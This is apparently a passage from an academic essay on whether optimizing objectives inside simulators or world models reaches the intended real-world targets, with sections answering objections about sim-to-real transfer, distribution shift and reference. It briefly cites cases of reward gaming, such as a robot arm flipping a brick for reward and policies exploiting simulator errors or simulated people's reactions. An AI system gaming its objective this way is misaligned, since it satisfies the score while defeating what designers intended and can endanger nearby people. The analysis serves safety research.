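Dickson's stronger point is that people can check only some assumptions. Smith expects models to work best where the relevant objects and relations are regular and well defined, as in a warehouse inventory, and to do much worse with conflict negotiations. A guarantee about a block on a table is feasible, but nobody has shown how to write a checkable world model that covers everything a highly capable AI system might do to people and institutions.

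Training the world model from data would save people from writing it, but accuracy on recorded data may not be enough to support a safety proof. In Singh's audit of learned simulators for one walking robot, better short-term predictions often went with policies that failed.

### Transfer often works

A critic could accept all this and still argue that the problem is minor, because robots trained in simulation can walk over rough ground, do flips and beat champion drone pilots, even though the simulators do not copy the world exactly. These successes would be hard to explain if optimizing inside a model were deeply flawed.

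Successful transfers from simulation are a serious objection to any claim that objectives defined over a model usually fail. They also show that a rough match is often enough, particularly when the policy can correct its own mistakes. But the argument above concerns how anyone finds out whether the match is good enough, and it does not predict failure. For the quadruped ANYmal, engineers trained policies with three models of its motors and learned only from trials on the robot that two of the models were useless.

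In some cases there is hardly any gap between model and world. Dharna and colleagues retell the story of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which in 2016 played a move against Lee Sedol that broke with centuries of human practice and helped win the game. The program could search for such moves inside a model because the rules of Go define the game completely, so a move that is legal in the model is also legal on the board. When the move appeared, some players wondered whether the person operating the program had made a mistake. Such a mistake was one of the few ways the real board could have differed from the model.

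So the objection holds against a general pessimism about models. It does not remove the need for outside evidence.

### Ordinary distribution shift

Machine-learning researchers call a difference between a system's training data and the data it later encounters *distribution shift*. On this view, the simulator and the world supply different distributions of states and rewards, and the concept of reference adds nothing. This description fits many failures in robot learning. Wrong friction values, motor delays and camera noise all change the distribution, which is why training on more varied simulators helps.

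To say that a variable's distribution has shifted between simulation and the real world, someone has to measure that variable in both. A penalty on how far MuJoCo lets two objects overlap has no physical counterpart, so there is no real-world distribution to compare with the simulated one.

Other failures involve no shift. The arm that flipped the brick would earn its reward on a real table too, with the same heights and probabilities. The circuit that evolved into a radio was scored on real hardware throughout. In both cases the score matched the measurements but not what the designers wanted.

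Distribution shift therefore covers most errors in simulated dynamics and sensing, which may be most of the practical problem. It does not cover scores whose terms refer to nothing in the world, or to the wrong thing.

### A cheap outside check

Robots are unusual because their failures are easy to see, as when one falls over. A trial takes minutes, the damage is often small, and the team can correct the simulator and try again. Many other objectives cannot be checked this way, so robots are a poor guide to how objectives in general will behave.

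This objection is largely right, and it mostly weakens the case for optimism. The methods that make simulation training work, such as fitting parameters, choosing ranges and retraining after a failure, all depend on physical trials. People who cannot run those trials cannot expect the same rate of success. Smith gave the example of the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s, which would have needed about ten million lines of code that nobody could test in a real attack. Climate scientists use their models to compare many possible futures, of which at most one will happen.

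Checking a robot's policy against the real world is not always easy either. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy that has exploited modelling errors can endanger people near the robot. They also note that simulators usually represent people as simple agents with fixed patterns of movement, so a policy could learn to take advantage of reactions that real people do not have. Testing for this with real people takes time and can put them at risk.

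The five steps did not depend on how easy the check is to run, so they apply to other objectives, although the success rates from robotics do not. If outside checks are rare, people can use indirect tests or follow Parker's advice to settle for a more modest purpose, such as using a model to find out what might happen rather than what will.

### Aiming at the world through a model

The last objection is that a robot's objective can refer to a physical block even though the robot computes it from an internal estimate. Similarly, a parent's desire for a child to be safe is about the child, even though the parent knows of the child only through perception and belief. The robot in the photograph example that preferred to push the block already had an objective of this kind. If an objective can refer to the world in this way, the contrast between objectives about a model and objectives about the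 world is false.

The objection is correct, and it fits the view of reference suggested by the Martian ball example. A variable stands for a block because of how people and instruments connect it to the block. A robot that keeps measuring the block, correcting its estimate, and acting on the correction maintains such a connection while it runs.

While a policy is training in simulation, its score usually depends only on the simulated numbers. Suppose one of those numbers is the position of a block. The designer's intention makes that number represent a particular real block, but training would produce exactly the same policy if the designer had a different block in mind, or none. The intention affects the policy only when someone tests the policy on the real block and changes the simulator or the reward because of the result.

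Even if the objective refers to the right thing, the model can still be inaccurate. The robot that scores its predictions rejects the photograph only because its model correctly predicts that a photograph would not move the block. If the model wrongly predicted that some other trick would move the block, the robot would choose that trick, even though its objective would still be about the block.
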